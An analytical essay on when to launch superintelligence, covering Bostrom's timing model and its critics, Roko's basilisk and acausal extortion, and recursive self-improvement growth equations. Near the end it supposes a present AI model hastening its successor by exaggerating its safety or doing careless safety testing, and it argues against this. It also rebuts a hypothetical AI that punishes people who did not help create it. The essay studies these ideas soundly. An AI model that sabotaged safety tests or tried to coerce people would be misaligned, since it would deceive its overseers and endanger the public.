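Several readers objected to leaving out future people. One argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble human survival on a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may deserve some weight in a mixed view, so it is worth knowing what it implies, but that it is not his whole ethics. He also noted that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

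A small concession to future people makes the wait much longer. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, one reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Each person's expected remaining life drops from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from almost 19% to about 6%. Most people probably care somewhat about what happens after their death, so they could reasonably prefer the longer wait even though the shorter one gives them more expected years of life.

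Another reader started from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then be just acceptable by the now-or-never formula, since average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. The reader expected nearly everyone to find this horrible. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of killing everybody is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild after the launch that kills 97%.

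Bostrom answered that the formula shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, and that his later models add some of what it omits. He also said there may be a moral difference between going out to kill people and allowing a technology to develop. Even if a lottery chose the victims fairly, it would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives.

The reply defends the 97% figure as arithmetic. But the reader also applied the argument to the later models, under which launching at a high risk can still be optimal. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the timing formula puts the launch at the point when the risk has fallen to 32%. Someone who would refuse to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries needs a reason to accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing is weaker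 here, because launching is also an act.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the people at risk have no say. His *Full speed ahead!* argues that most people's actual preferences differ greatly from a wish to maximise their own healthy years. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that the paper does not mention consent.

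Häggström also notes that in some cases launching at once is optimal in the model despite a 95% risk. This is true only if safety work makes no progress. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the optimal wait in the same model is 15.5 years.

When a forum reader raised a similar complaint about preferences, Bostrom replied that in the surgery case the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that calculating the odds can inform the choice whoever makes it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's question about who may act on it, because launching a superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including those who said no.

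Bostrom's timing model is closer to his opponents' position than the dispute suggests. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. Both men want the benefits of superintelligence eventually, but they expect one built in haste to kill the same sick and dying people it was supposed to save. If the starting risk is 99%, which is close to their view, waiting is also best in Bostrom's model. The best wait is almost 16 years if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, and forever if it achieves nothing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous a launch would be.

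Yudkowsky and Soares also describe ways of helping the dying without superintelligence. Ordinary biomedical research can continue, AI built for narrow medical tasks can speed it up, and brain preservation might keep people intact so that later medicine could revive them. Bostrom agrees that such advances would justify a longer wait. He thinks it might be best to launch superintelligence 50 years from now if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates the likelihood of such a breakthrough, even though he admits it would greatly change the answer. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that progress on ageing has been slow, and that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation even though existing methods may work.

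If preservation gave everyone who died during the wait an even chance of later revival, the best launch date in the worked example would move from about nine years away to about 17, even at Bostrom's exaggerated death rate. An individual who trusts preservation could sign up for it and be more patient. But it changes little for the world as a whole while almost nobody uses it.

### When the cures would arrive

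In these models, the death rate drops to its new level on the day of a successful launch. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt this when he discusses AI slightly short of superintelligence. He expects such AI to reduce deaths only slowly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Treatments developed by a superintelligence would also have to go through those trials and reach patients through the same hospitals.

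In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI more capable than the best human scientists to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought it would still take years because more intelligence doesn't speed up everything. Cells and animals take time to grow, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Some questions need data that nobody has collected yet. Laws and habits can also hold up a technology that works, as has happened with nuclear power.

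Amodei was fairly optimistic about clinical trials. He argued that they are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect a benefit. Trials of treatments with large effects can go much faster, and he cited the COVID-19 vaccines, which were approved in about nine months. The rejuvenation Bostrom imagines would have an enormous effect. About 5% of 80-year-olds in rich countries die within a year. In a trial with 1,000 of them in each group, around 50 people would die in the untreated group and perhaps one in the treated group, so one year would be enough to show whether the treatment worked. Harms that appear only after decades would still take that long to find, and a treatment that only slowed ageing a little would need a much longer trial.

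Experience with drugs designed by AI suggests that the early stages of development can speed up well before the later ones do. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. This took about 18 months, far less than usual, but testing the drug in people then took years. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* on a trial in which 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the drug needs larger and longer trials before doctors can rely on it.

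Institutions may be even slower. In June 2026, Amodei compared AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He thought AI at the level of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely within a year or two if existing trends held. According to Fortune (2026), he expects such AI to take a while to spread through the economy, so he predicts it will displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. That forecast concerns jobs, but hospitals and regulators also have to change how they work before patients benefit from a discovery.

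A fixed lag between launch and cures has little effect on the best launch date. Suppose cures always arrive ten years after a successful launch, and people die at the old rate until then. At Bostrom's death rate, a success is then worth about 1,100 years to the average person instead of 1,400. The limit in the now-or-never choice falls only from 97% to 96%, and the best wait in the worked example is still about nine and a half years. Many people will die during the lag whenever the launch takes place, so their deaths are no reason to prefer one date over another, and each year of delay still pushes the cures back by a year.

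The lag matters more if it shrinks during the wait. Regulators could prepare faster trials, hospitals could expand, and existing AI could do some of the biology in advance. If each year of waiting shortened the later lag by six months, that year would push the cures back by only six months, and delay would cause half as many deaths as it would with a fixed lag. If the lag shrank by a full year for every year of waiting, the cures would arrive on the same date either way.

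If a superintelligence brought a smaller medical gain, it would still be worth some risk to the people alive today, but they would have less reason to hurry. In his 2024 essay, Amodei thought that a century's progress might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. A 30-year-old would then have 120 years left instead of 1,400. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would be 67%, and the best wait in the worked example would be about 13 years.

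### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI to gain "an extra year or two". At present death rates, about 62 million people would die during one extra year and 124 million during two. These figures are the most deaths the delay could cause if it pushed every cure back by its full length. The likely number is lower, because a superintelligence might fail and prevent no deaths, and even a successful one would not prevent them all.

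If a successful launch would eventually prevent three-quarters of deaths, a year's delay loses about 47 million lives. With a 20% risk that the launch kills everyone, the expected loss falls to about 37 million lives, or 74 million for a two-year delay, which is a little under 1% of the world's population. A two-year delay would therefore save more existing people than it lost if it lowered the risk of the launch from 20% to 19%. With Bostrom's constant death rate and no allowance for deaths that medicine cannot prevent, the delay would have to lower the risk to about 16%.

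Nobody knows how much a two-year delay would improve safety, which would depend on how developers used the time. If safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point a year, as the 2022 course project guessed, the delay would save about twice as many existing people as would die because of it. If rivals kept building at full speed, or if developers spent the time making the systems more capable rather than safer, the delay could cause tens of millions of deaths and leave the launch as dangerous as before.

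## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would seek its own earlier creation

A benevolent superintelligence might well wish that its makers had launched it sooner, because it would know that the launch had gone well. When its makers chose the date, they would have had to allow for the chance that the launch would go wrong. By the time the superintelligence could form that wish, the date would be settled, so it could have sought an earlier one only if it could somehow influence its makers' past decisions.

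### Maximising and other kinds of benevolence

The wish to have been created earlier comes most naturally to a maximiser, an agent that always prefers the outcome with more good in it, however small the difference. If two histories differ only in that help arrives a day earlier in one, a benevolent maximiser prefers that one. It would value its own existence only as a means to that good. It would rather people had built a different benevolent system if that system could have done the same work a year earlier, and it would rather not exist if humanity would have done better with no superintelligence at all.

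Benevolent people seldom try to do as much good as possible. A devoted doctor goes home at the end of her shift, and she doesn't operate on patients who refuse, even when she is sure the operation would help them. A superintelligence could have similar limits, and each would have a different effect on whether it would want to have been created earlier.

Suppose a benevolent superintelligence only wanted outcomes to be good enough, and didn't mind how far they exceeded its standard. If the standard is that humanity flourishes for at least a million years, arrival in 2030 or 2040 would meet it, and the system has no preference between them. But if the standard is that nobody alive in 2030 dies of disease before 100, arrival in 2040 fails it, because hundreds of millions of people would die during the wait, most of them younger than that. The system would then want the earlier date as much as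 any maximiser would.

Respect for rights limits what an agent does but may not change what it hopes for. Someone can be glad of an inheritance and still be unwilling to hasten the death that brings it. Similarly, a system that respects rights might wish it had arrived in 2030, yet refuse to deceive or frighten anyone to make that happen, even if it could.

Consent can change how a benevolent system would rank launch dates. Suppose most people would refuse a launch in 2030 but agree to one in 2040, after seeing more evidence that it was safe. A system that treated consent as essential, as Häggström does, would rank 2040 first despite the deaths in between. If it instead treated consent as one good among several, it would weigh consent against those deaths and could rank either date first.

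Neither the definition of benevolence nor CEV, which would take its standards from whatever people wanted on reflection, determines which of these agents a benevolent superintelligence would be. A preference for earlier arrival follows directly from benevolence only for the maximiser, and only when other things are equal.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Other things are not equal if haste makes a harmful system more likely. For the two dates used earlier, suppose a launch in 2030 has an 80% chance of producing a benevolent system and a launch in 2040 has a 90% chance. Suppose also that a benevolent system is worth 100 if it arrives in 2030 and 99 in 2040, and that a harmful one is worth nothing.

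People deciding in advance should wait, because waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 99 = 89.1, while building the system in 2030 has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80. A benevolent system that looks back and takes its own benevolence for granted compares 99 with 100, so it wishes it had been created in 2030. Both calculations are correct, but they give different answers because the second leaves out the possibility that haste would have produced a different, harmful system.

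But a benevolent system launched in 2040 has no good reason to leave that branch out. It knows that its own launch went well after ten more years of safety work, but not whether a launch without that work would have. Suppose the 2040 launch succeeds in 90 of 100 possible histories. If the extra work never does any harm, the 2030 launch would have succeeded in 80 of those 90 and failed in the other ten. Given that its own launch succeeded, the system would value a 2030 launch at 100 × 80/90, or about 88.9, which is less than the 99 it knows humanity got.

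| Who is judging | Launch in 2030 | Launch in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| People deciding in advance | 80 | 89.1 |
| A system that assumes it would have been benevolent in 2030 too | 100 | 99 |
| A benevolent system launched in 2040 that doesn't assume this | 88.9 | 99 |

Each figure in the last row is the corresponding figure in the first row divided by 0.9, so these two judges will always agree about which date was better, however much is lost by waiting. A careful system would wish that its makers had launched earlier only if launching earlier had been the better bet. The maximiser in the original argument instead wants to have existed exactly as it is, ten years sooner, which was not an option for anyone in 2030.

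A system launched in 2030 has more reason to be pleased with haste, because it knows that haste worked. But like someone who has won a reckless bet, it can be glad of the result and still think that taking the risk was a mistake.

The essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), from the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a starker example of the same conflict. God tosses a coin. On tails, he gives a million dollars to anyone who would have paid him $5 on heads. The coin comes up heads, and he asks for the $5. Paying now gains nothing, because the million was available only on tails. But anyone programming an AI before the toss would want it to pay, because an AI that pays on heads gains almost $500,000 on average. An agent can therefore judge its options by what is best now or by which policy was best before the outcome was known.

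### Agents that can predict each other

Causes come before their effects, so nothing a superintelligence does can change the date on which people built it. People can act because they expect a future agent to exist, but the agent doesn't normally cause them to do so. Parents who save for a child they haven't yet had are acting on their own expectation, and they would save just as much if the child never came. Some decision theorists make an exception when the expectation comes from an accurate model of how the agent reasons.

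The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change the contents and taking both always adds $1,000. Yet people who take both boxes get $11,000 on average, while those who take only the opaque box get $990,000.

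In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In their theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, taking into account everything that computes that procedure, including the predictor's model of the agent. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both show 7336.

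They apply the same reasoning to two people who know that they think exactly alike and must choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1 million. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one cooperates, that person gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. If they use causal reasoning, both defect, since defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does, and each gets $1,000. If they use functional decision theory, both cooperate, since each knows that the other will make the same choice, and each gets $1 million.

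This requires more than a correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but an artery defect makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, but quitting would protect nobody. The defect contains no model of the smoker's choice, so it doesn't vary with that choice as the prediction in Newcomb's problem does. Roko's argument is weakest where it requires a real model.

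### What Roko argued

If agents can cooperate by modeling each other, they might also strike bargains without ever meeting. LessWrong's page *Acausal Trade* describes such bargains between agents that cannot interact, for instance because one lives in the other's future. In July 2010, Roko suggested that a future agent could make threats in the same way.

*Roko's basilisk*, the forum's page on the episode, explains the idea with two characters. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will run later. Alice has read Bob's source code, so she knows he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will run one day, she has a reason to leave the money, although he does not exist yet. This wouldn't work if Bob followed causal decision theory. Once running, he would see that Alice's choice was in the past and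 would not waste resources on punishing her, and Alice could read that in his code as well. For the arrangement to work, Bob must treat his own decision and Alice's model of it as a single thing.

In Roko's version, a superintelligence that follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would punish anyone who knew about existential risk and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing it. Fear of punishment would bring in more donations and so make a good outcome more likely. Roko thought the system would single out people who had thought about this argument, because they could better model the system. He called the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

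The name "basilisk" comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely learning of the argument is supposed to put the reader in danger. In the best-known version, the system punishes anyone who didn't help to create it, which readers often take to mean creating it sooner. This version also has a flaw. Punishing someone for a past choice makes sense only to a system that judges by the policy that was best in advance, like the agent that pays God the $5. The demand for speed, however, usually makes sense only when judged after the outcome is known. In advance, haste could also have led people to build something harmful, so a system that judges by the best advance policy would have wanted them to take care, unless waiting was the greater danger.

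Roko presented the argument as a reason not to build a powerful AI of this kind, because he thought it would do terrible things in the name of human values. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger quotes an exchange from the original thread in which another user remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, and no extra donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out such punishments.

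### Why the threat fails

A superintelligence would have a reason to punish only if punishing gained it something. Let *a* be the chance that a person helps if the system really will punish people who don't, and let *b* be the chance that the same person helps if it won't. If *V* is the value of the help and *C* is the cost of carrying out the punishment, the system gains

(*a* − *b*) × *V* − *C*.

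Under causal decision theory, a superintelligence would gain nothing by punishing people who had not helped create it, so punishment would have only drawbacks. By the time the system exists, each person has already helped or not, and punishing them can't change that. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle when he explained in 2014 why the argument fails.

Under functional decision theory, *a* and *b* could differ, but only if a person's expectations depend on what the system will really do. Alice meets this condition because she has read Bob's code. Nobody can read the code of a superintelligence that nobody has designed. Someone who has read about Roko's argument and pictures a vengeful AI will be just as frightened whether or not the real system turns out to be vengeful, so *a* and *b* are the same for that person. The system has already received whatever help the fear produced,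 and it can avoid spending resources on punishment. Imagining a future AI doesn't reproduce its decision, just as imagining a calculator without doing the sum doesn't produce 7336.

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a target even if they tried. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a post by the LessWrong user Raemon, adds that modelling a superintelligence closely enough to make a specific deal with it would take an enormous brain, perhaps the size of a planet.

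If *V* is astronomically large, even a tiny difference between *a* and *b* could justify the punishment, but only if that difference is positive. For someone who can't tell a system that will punish from one that won't, the difference is zero, and so is its product with *V*. For someone who could tell, the difference might well be negative, because people have good reason to prevent a superintelligence that really would torture people. Roko reacted that way to a merely imagined one. The larger *V* is, the more such a system would lose by driving its supporters away.

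A person can also refuse to act on threats of this kind. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates why refusing can leave an agent better off. In its example, an AI has grown rich by trading shares, and a researcher who can read its source code has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. He can plant the virus and then demand $100 million to stop it going off, but he is cautious and will plant it only if he is sure that the AI will pay. An AI that follows causal decision theory will pay once the virus is in place, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the code, so he plants the virus. If he sees instead that the AI would refuse, he doesn't plant the virus, and the AI loses nothing.

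Some people worry instead that ignoring the threat would be a sign that they are among those the system will punish. Another example from Soares and Fallenstein shows what is wrong with acting to produce good signs. The trading AI assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly. He sends a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. An AI that chooses actions for what they indicate pays when the letter comes, because paying would mean that there is no scandal. But paying can't prevent a scandal. AIs that would pay lose about $100 million on average, almost all of it to the researcher, while AIs that would refuse lose $600,000, the average cost of the scandal.

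Nobody has proved that a well-designed agent can resist every form of blackmail. The decision theories that Roko relied on are not fully worked out, and *Roko's basilisk* describes defining a blackmail-free equilibrium as an unsolved problem. Many decision theorists also reject functional decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz, one of its critics, uses blackmail to illustrate the standard view that it can be better to be irrational. In his example, Stormy blackmails Donald over an embarrassing secret. Once she has threatened him, paying is his best option, but she wouldn't have tried if she had known that he would refuse and expose her.

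This dispute does not rescue Roko's argument. If the standard view is right, a rational person might give in to blackmail, but a rational superintelligence would have no reason to punish anyone for past actions. If functional decision theory is right, the superintelligence could have a reason to punish, but people who reasoned the same way would refuse to give in, so it would gain nothing. The remaining case is a system that might follow through on its threat and a person who would give in. That person is still protected by not knowing whether the system would punish them, because the system then gains nothing by punishing.

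Nobody knows what such a system would want people to do, either. We can imagine an AI that punishes people for not helping it, but also a rival AI that punishes people for helping the first one. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a benevolent system might deliberately undo whatever blackmailers had gained, to remove the motive for blackmail. No course of action would satisfy all these systems. This reply is weaker than the others, because the opposing possibilities may not be equally likely and so may not cancel out. The AI that punishes people for not helping is the most famous, but its fame comes from a forum post and isn't evidence about what anyone will build.

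Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, thinks it is a mistake to dwell on a single threatening agent. If distant agents can reach agreements by reasoning about each other, he expects general norms to matter more than one-on-one deals, and to include familiar ones such as getting others' consent before crossing their boundaries. A reviewer found this partly plausible, but saw little mathematical support for the emphasis on boundaries and doubted that such norms would necessarily protect humans, who might not count as advanced enough. Critch's view is encouraging but speculative, and the case against Roko's argument doesn't depend on it.

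Finally, no one would expect a benevolent system to torture people for not donating. Yudkowsky denied that an AI that did this could count as friendly, or even as utilitarian. A system bound by rights or consent would rule it out. A system that followed humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do it only if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on it, which is hard to believe. A pure maximiser might consider it, but would find that it caused terrible suffering for no gain. A harmful superintelligence would have no moral objection to punishing people, but it would also gain nothing by doing so.

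Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years, but he later explained that he never thought Roko was right. He was angry that Roko, who believed he had found a dangerous idea, had published it, and he feared that some unknown variant might be harmful. His response alarms some readers because it looks as though he believed the argument. Other users had rejected the argument as soon as Roko posted it, but the ban kept them from explaining why, and rumours spread on outside websites instead.

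Raemon reports that about once a month a new user arrives at LessWrong frightened by the idea, and that explanations rarely help for long because the person soon thinks of another special case. In every such case, either the threat is empty or it could work only on someone who had modelled the system in great detail, and in that case thinking harder about it is the wrong response. Raemon recommends sleep, exercise, company and other things to think about, and a therapist or psychiatrist if the worry persists. He says he knows roughly 100 people who take bargains of this kind seriously as a theory, and that they don't worry about extortion and get on with their lives. One commenter agreed that such threats probably don't work between people and AI, but worried about how superintelligences might treat each other later.

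### Influence through ordinary causes

The idea of a benevolent superintelligence can still affect when people build one. Someone who reads Bostrom's estimates of what is lost through delay may go to work for an AI company, invest in one or campaign against a pause. The cause in each case is an argument that a person wrote, not the superintelligence it describes, which may never exist.

People who find the argument persuasive have to decide before they know the outcome. As with the two-year delay considered earlier, even a small change in the risk can outweigh the lives that speed would save, however grateful a benevolent system and the people it saved would be for every month gained.

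Developers could also create real incentives of the kind Roko imagined. A reader of the LessWrong page asked about an AI that helps everyone who tried to create it and does nothing to anyone else. A company could promise today to build its system that way, and people might work harder as a result. They would be relying on the company, as employees do when they accept shares in place of pay, without any influence from the future. Developers could also promise that their system would never punish anyone for failing to help, which is close to the change Roko wanted.

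Present AI systems are another ordinary cause. Developers already use them to write code and run experiments for later models, so they can affect when those models arrive. A model that writes good code on request speeds up the next model whatever goals it has, if it has any.

Suppose, though, that a present model did have the good of humanity as its own goal. Like its developers, it couldn't know whether the next system would turn out well. Its successor might not share its goals, so the model would have no reason to treat the successor's early arrival as its own. It could push for an earlier launch openly by arguing for it, or dishonestly by exaggerating how safe the next system was or by doing careless work on safety tests. On the figures used earlier, a benevolent model should do neither. It should favour a launch in 2030 over one in 2040 only if its own work could raise the chance of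 a good launch in 2030 from 80% to more than 89%, and the required chance would be higher still if that work also made a launch in 2040 safer.

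## How recursive self-improvement could make progress fast

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

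Good's argument is incomplete, because a machine that designs better than any person may still be unable to design one much better than itself. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, gives a counterexample in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 50% more capable, and each later gain is half the previous one. Capability then rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, always increasing but never reaching 2.

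So Good also needs the premise that each machine can make the next improvement at least as easily as its predecessor made the last one. The problems can get harder, as long as the machines' ability to solve them grows at least as fast. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a version of this premise, the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As Roman Yampolskiy notes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Chalmers needs the thesis for his proof that a series of slightly better machines ends in superintelligence.

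If each machine can build a successor that is 10% more capable than itself, 73 generations give a thousandfold gain. That takes 73 years if a generation lasts a year, and about six years if it lasts a month. So even if the thesis is true, progress is fast only if the generations are short.

### One trip round the loop

In an AI company today, each cycle of self-improvement begins with the company's best model. Copies of that model suggest changes to the training method, write code and train small models to test which changes work. The company puts the successful changes into a large training run, which can take months, and tests the result. The next cycle begins when the new model takes over the research. People may still choose the goals and check the work. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" even for cases in which people do almost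 everything.

Some loops are much shorter or longer than this. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Finding a better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to stop producing improvements early, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold around the same model will find some improvements and then run out.

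AI has been doing parts of this work for a decade. Ord's first example is a 2016 project in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks. In 2022 another system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic inside a neural network.

### The growth equation

Much recent work models the loop with one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*ʳ.

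Here *A* is the AI's capability, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* sets the starting pace. The exponent *r* determines the shape of the growth. If *r* is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed, so growth is exponential and each doubling takes the same time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, but the equation might still accurately describe a long stretch of progress before something stops it.

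The exponent comes from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by 2 to the power λ (lambda), where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, so with the same number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2 to the power β (beta).

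Jones was writing about human researchers, and a fixed number of them would make slower and slower progress. AI can add to their number. Let *A* measure efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing yields. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of artificial researchers that the same chips can run, and the exponent becomes

*r* = 1 + λ − β.

If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 52%. If β is 0.4, harder problems then cut that pace by 24%, so the percentage growth rate is 15% higher than before the doubling, and *r* is 1.2. If β is 0.8, harder problems cut the pace by 43%, so the growth rate is 13% lower, and *r* is 0.8. Progress speeds up whenever λ is larger than β. This calculation holds the chips and the human workforce fixed, so the acceleration sustains itself without growing input from outside.

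The size of *r* makes a great difference to the time involved. Let capability start out growing at a rate that would double it in a year if the rate held steady:

| *r* | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.2 years | 21.5 years | 107 years | never |
| 1.0 | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 6.8 years | 7.2 years |

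By the tenth doubling, the time per doubling is nearly four years in the top row and about three months in the bottom row. But the three cases are hard to tell apart early on. The first tenfold gain takes between two and a half and a little over four years, depending on the case. Ord warns that measurements of AI capability are rough, while the long-run behaviour near the threshold depends on very small differences.

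Some papers express the threshold differently. In the simplest case, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the ratio of λ to β, which has to exceed 1. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, this ratio is 1.5, whereas Ord's *r* is 1.2. The ratio and *r* pass 1 at the same point, but their values are easy to confuse.

A self-improvement loop can produce gains in every round and still slow down. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. The new process saves $300,000 a year, so recovering its cost takes over 16 years. The research succeeded, but the savings are too small to fund another round of the same size. Chipmakers have a similar loop, because better chips run chip-design software faster, but it has not produced runaway improvement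 in chips.

### Why the length of a step matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new AI system is no use until its training is finished. Ord shows that singular growth is much harder to get when a mathematical model of the loop includes this delay.

If *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and capability *A* starts at 2, the continuous version reaches infinity after half a year. If the same rule is instead applied once a year, each step adds the square of *A* to *A*. Capability stays at 2 for the first year, then jumps to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after four years, more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite because only a finite number of steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for steps of a month or a day.

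Self-improvement can reach infinity only if the generation time (the time one trip round the loop takes) shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Trips of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly. More than 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, but their total length still grows without limit. The gains from each trip needn't grow, but their total must not level off at a finite ceiling, as it does in Walsh's example. Adding the same small amount on each trip is enough if the trips shorten fast enough.

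Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a loop in 1985. Suppose artificial researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. This example is the growth equation with *r* = 2, because it assumes that researchers never duplicate effort (λ = 1) and that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0).

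If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make the new chips, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years. Speed then doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth at a factor of 16 a year. Four years after the start, speed has risen 32-fold instead of becoming infinite. It reaches a thousandfold increase after five and a quarter years and a millionfold increase after seven and three-quarters.

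The floor therefore removes the infinity but delays the thousandfold gain by only 15 months. The floor matters more for the most extreme forecasts. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. AI systems would have to design, build and test an endless series of successors in the last three days or so, between the thousandfold gain and infinity.

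Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. This happens if each trip brings a larger percentage gain than the one before, or while the trips are still getting shorter. Ord imagines a measure of capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite, although someone used to the standard equation would conclude that *r* is above 1 and that it would.

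Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might well pass through several phases. At first, progress runs at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and growth speeds up. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into an exponential much faster than the initial pace, and finally it levels off near some ceiling. The ceiling could come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or from a lack of data about things people seldom write down. It might be well below the best intelligence that physics allows, so an explosion could stop short of superintelligence.

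Ord points out that none of this makes the process safe or slow. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. We can't tell from measurements of *r* alone whether an explosion will continue, because the outcome depends on the whole course of growth, including growth that hasn't happened yet.

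### Efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence

In recent models, *A* usually stands for efficiency because people can measure it. If a new method gets the same performance from half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Intelligence has no agreed unit or definition.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the unit of measurement. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen by roughly the same number of points each year, which is linear growth. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord shows that the test for singular growth gives the same answer on both scales, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. The test for faster-than-exponential growth can give different answers on the two scales.

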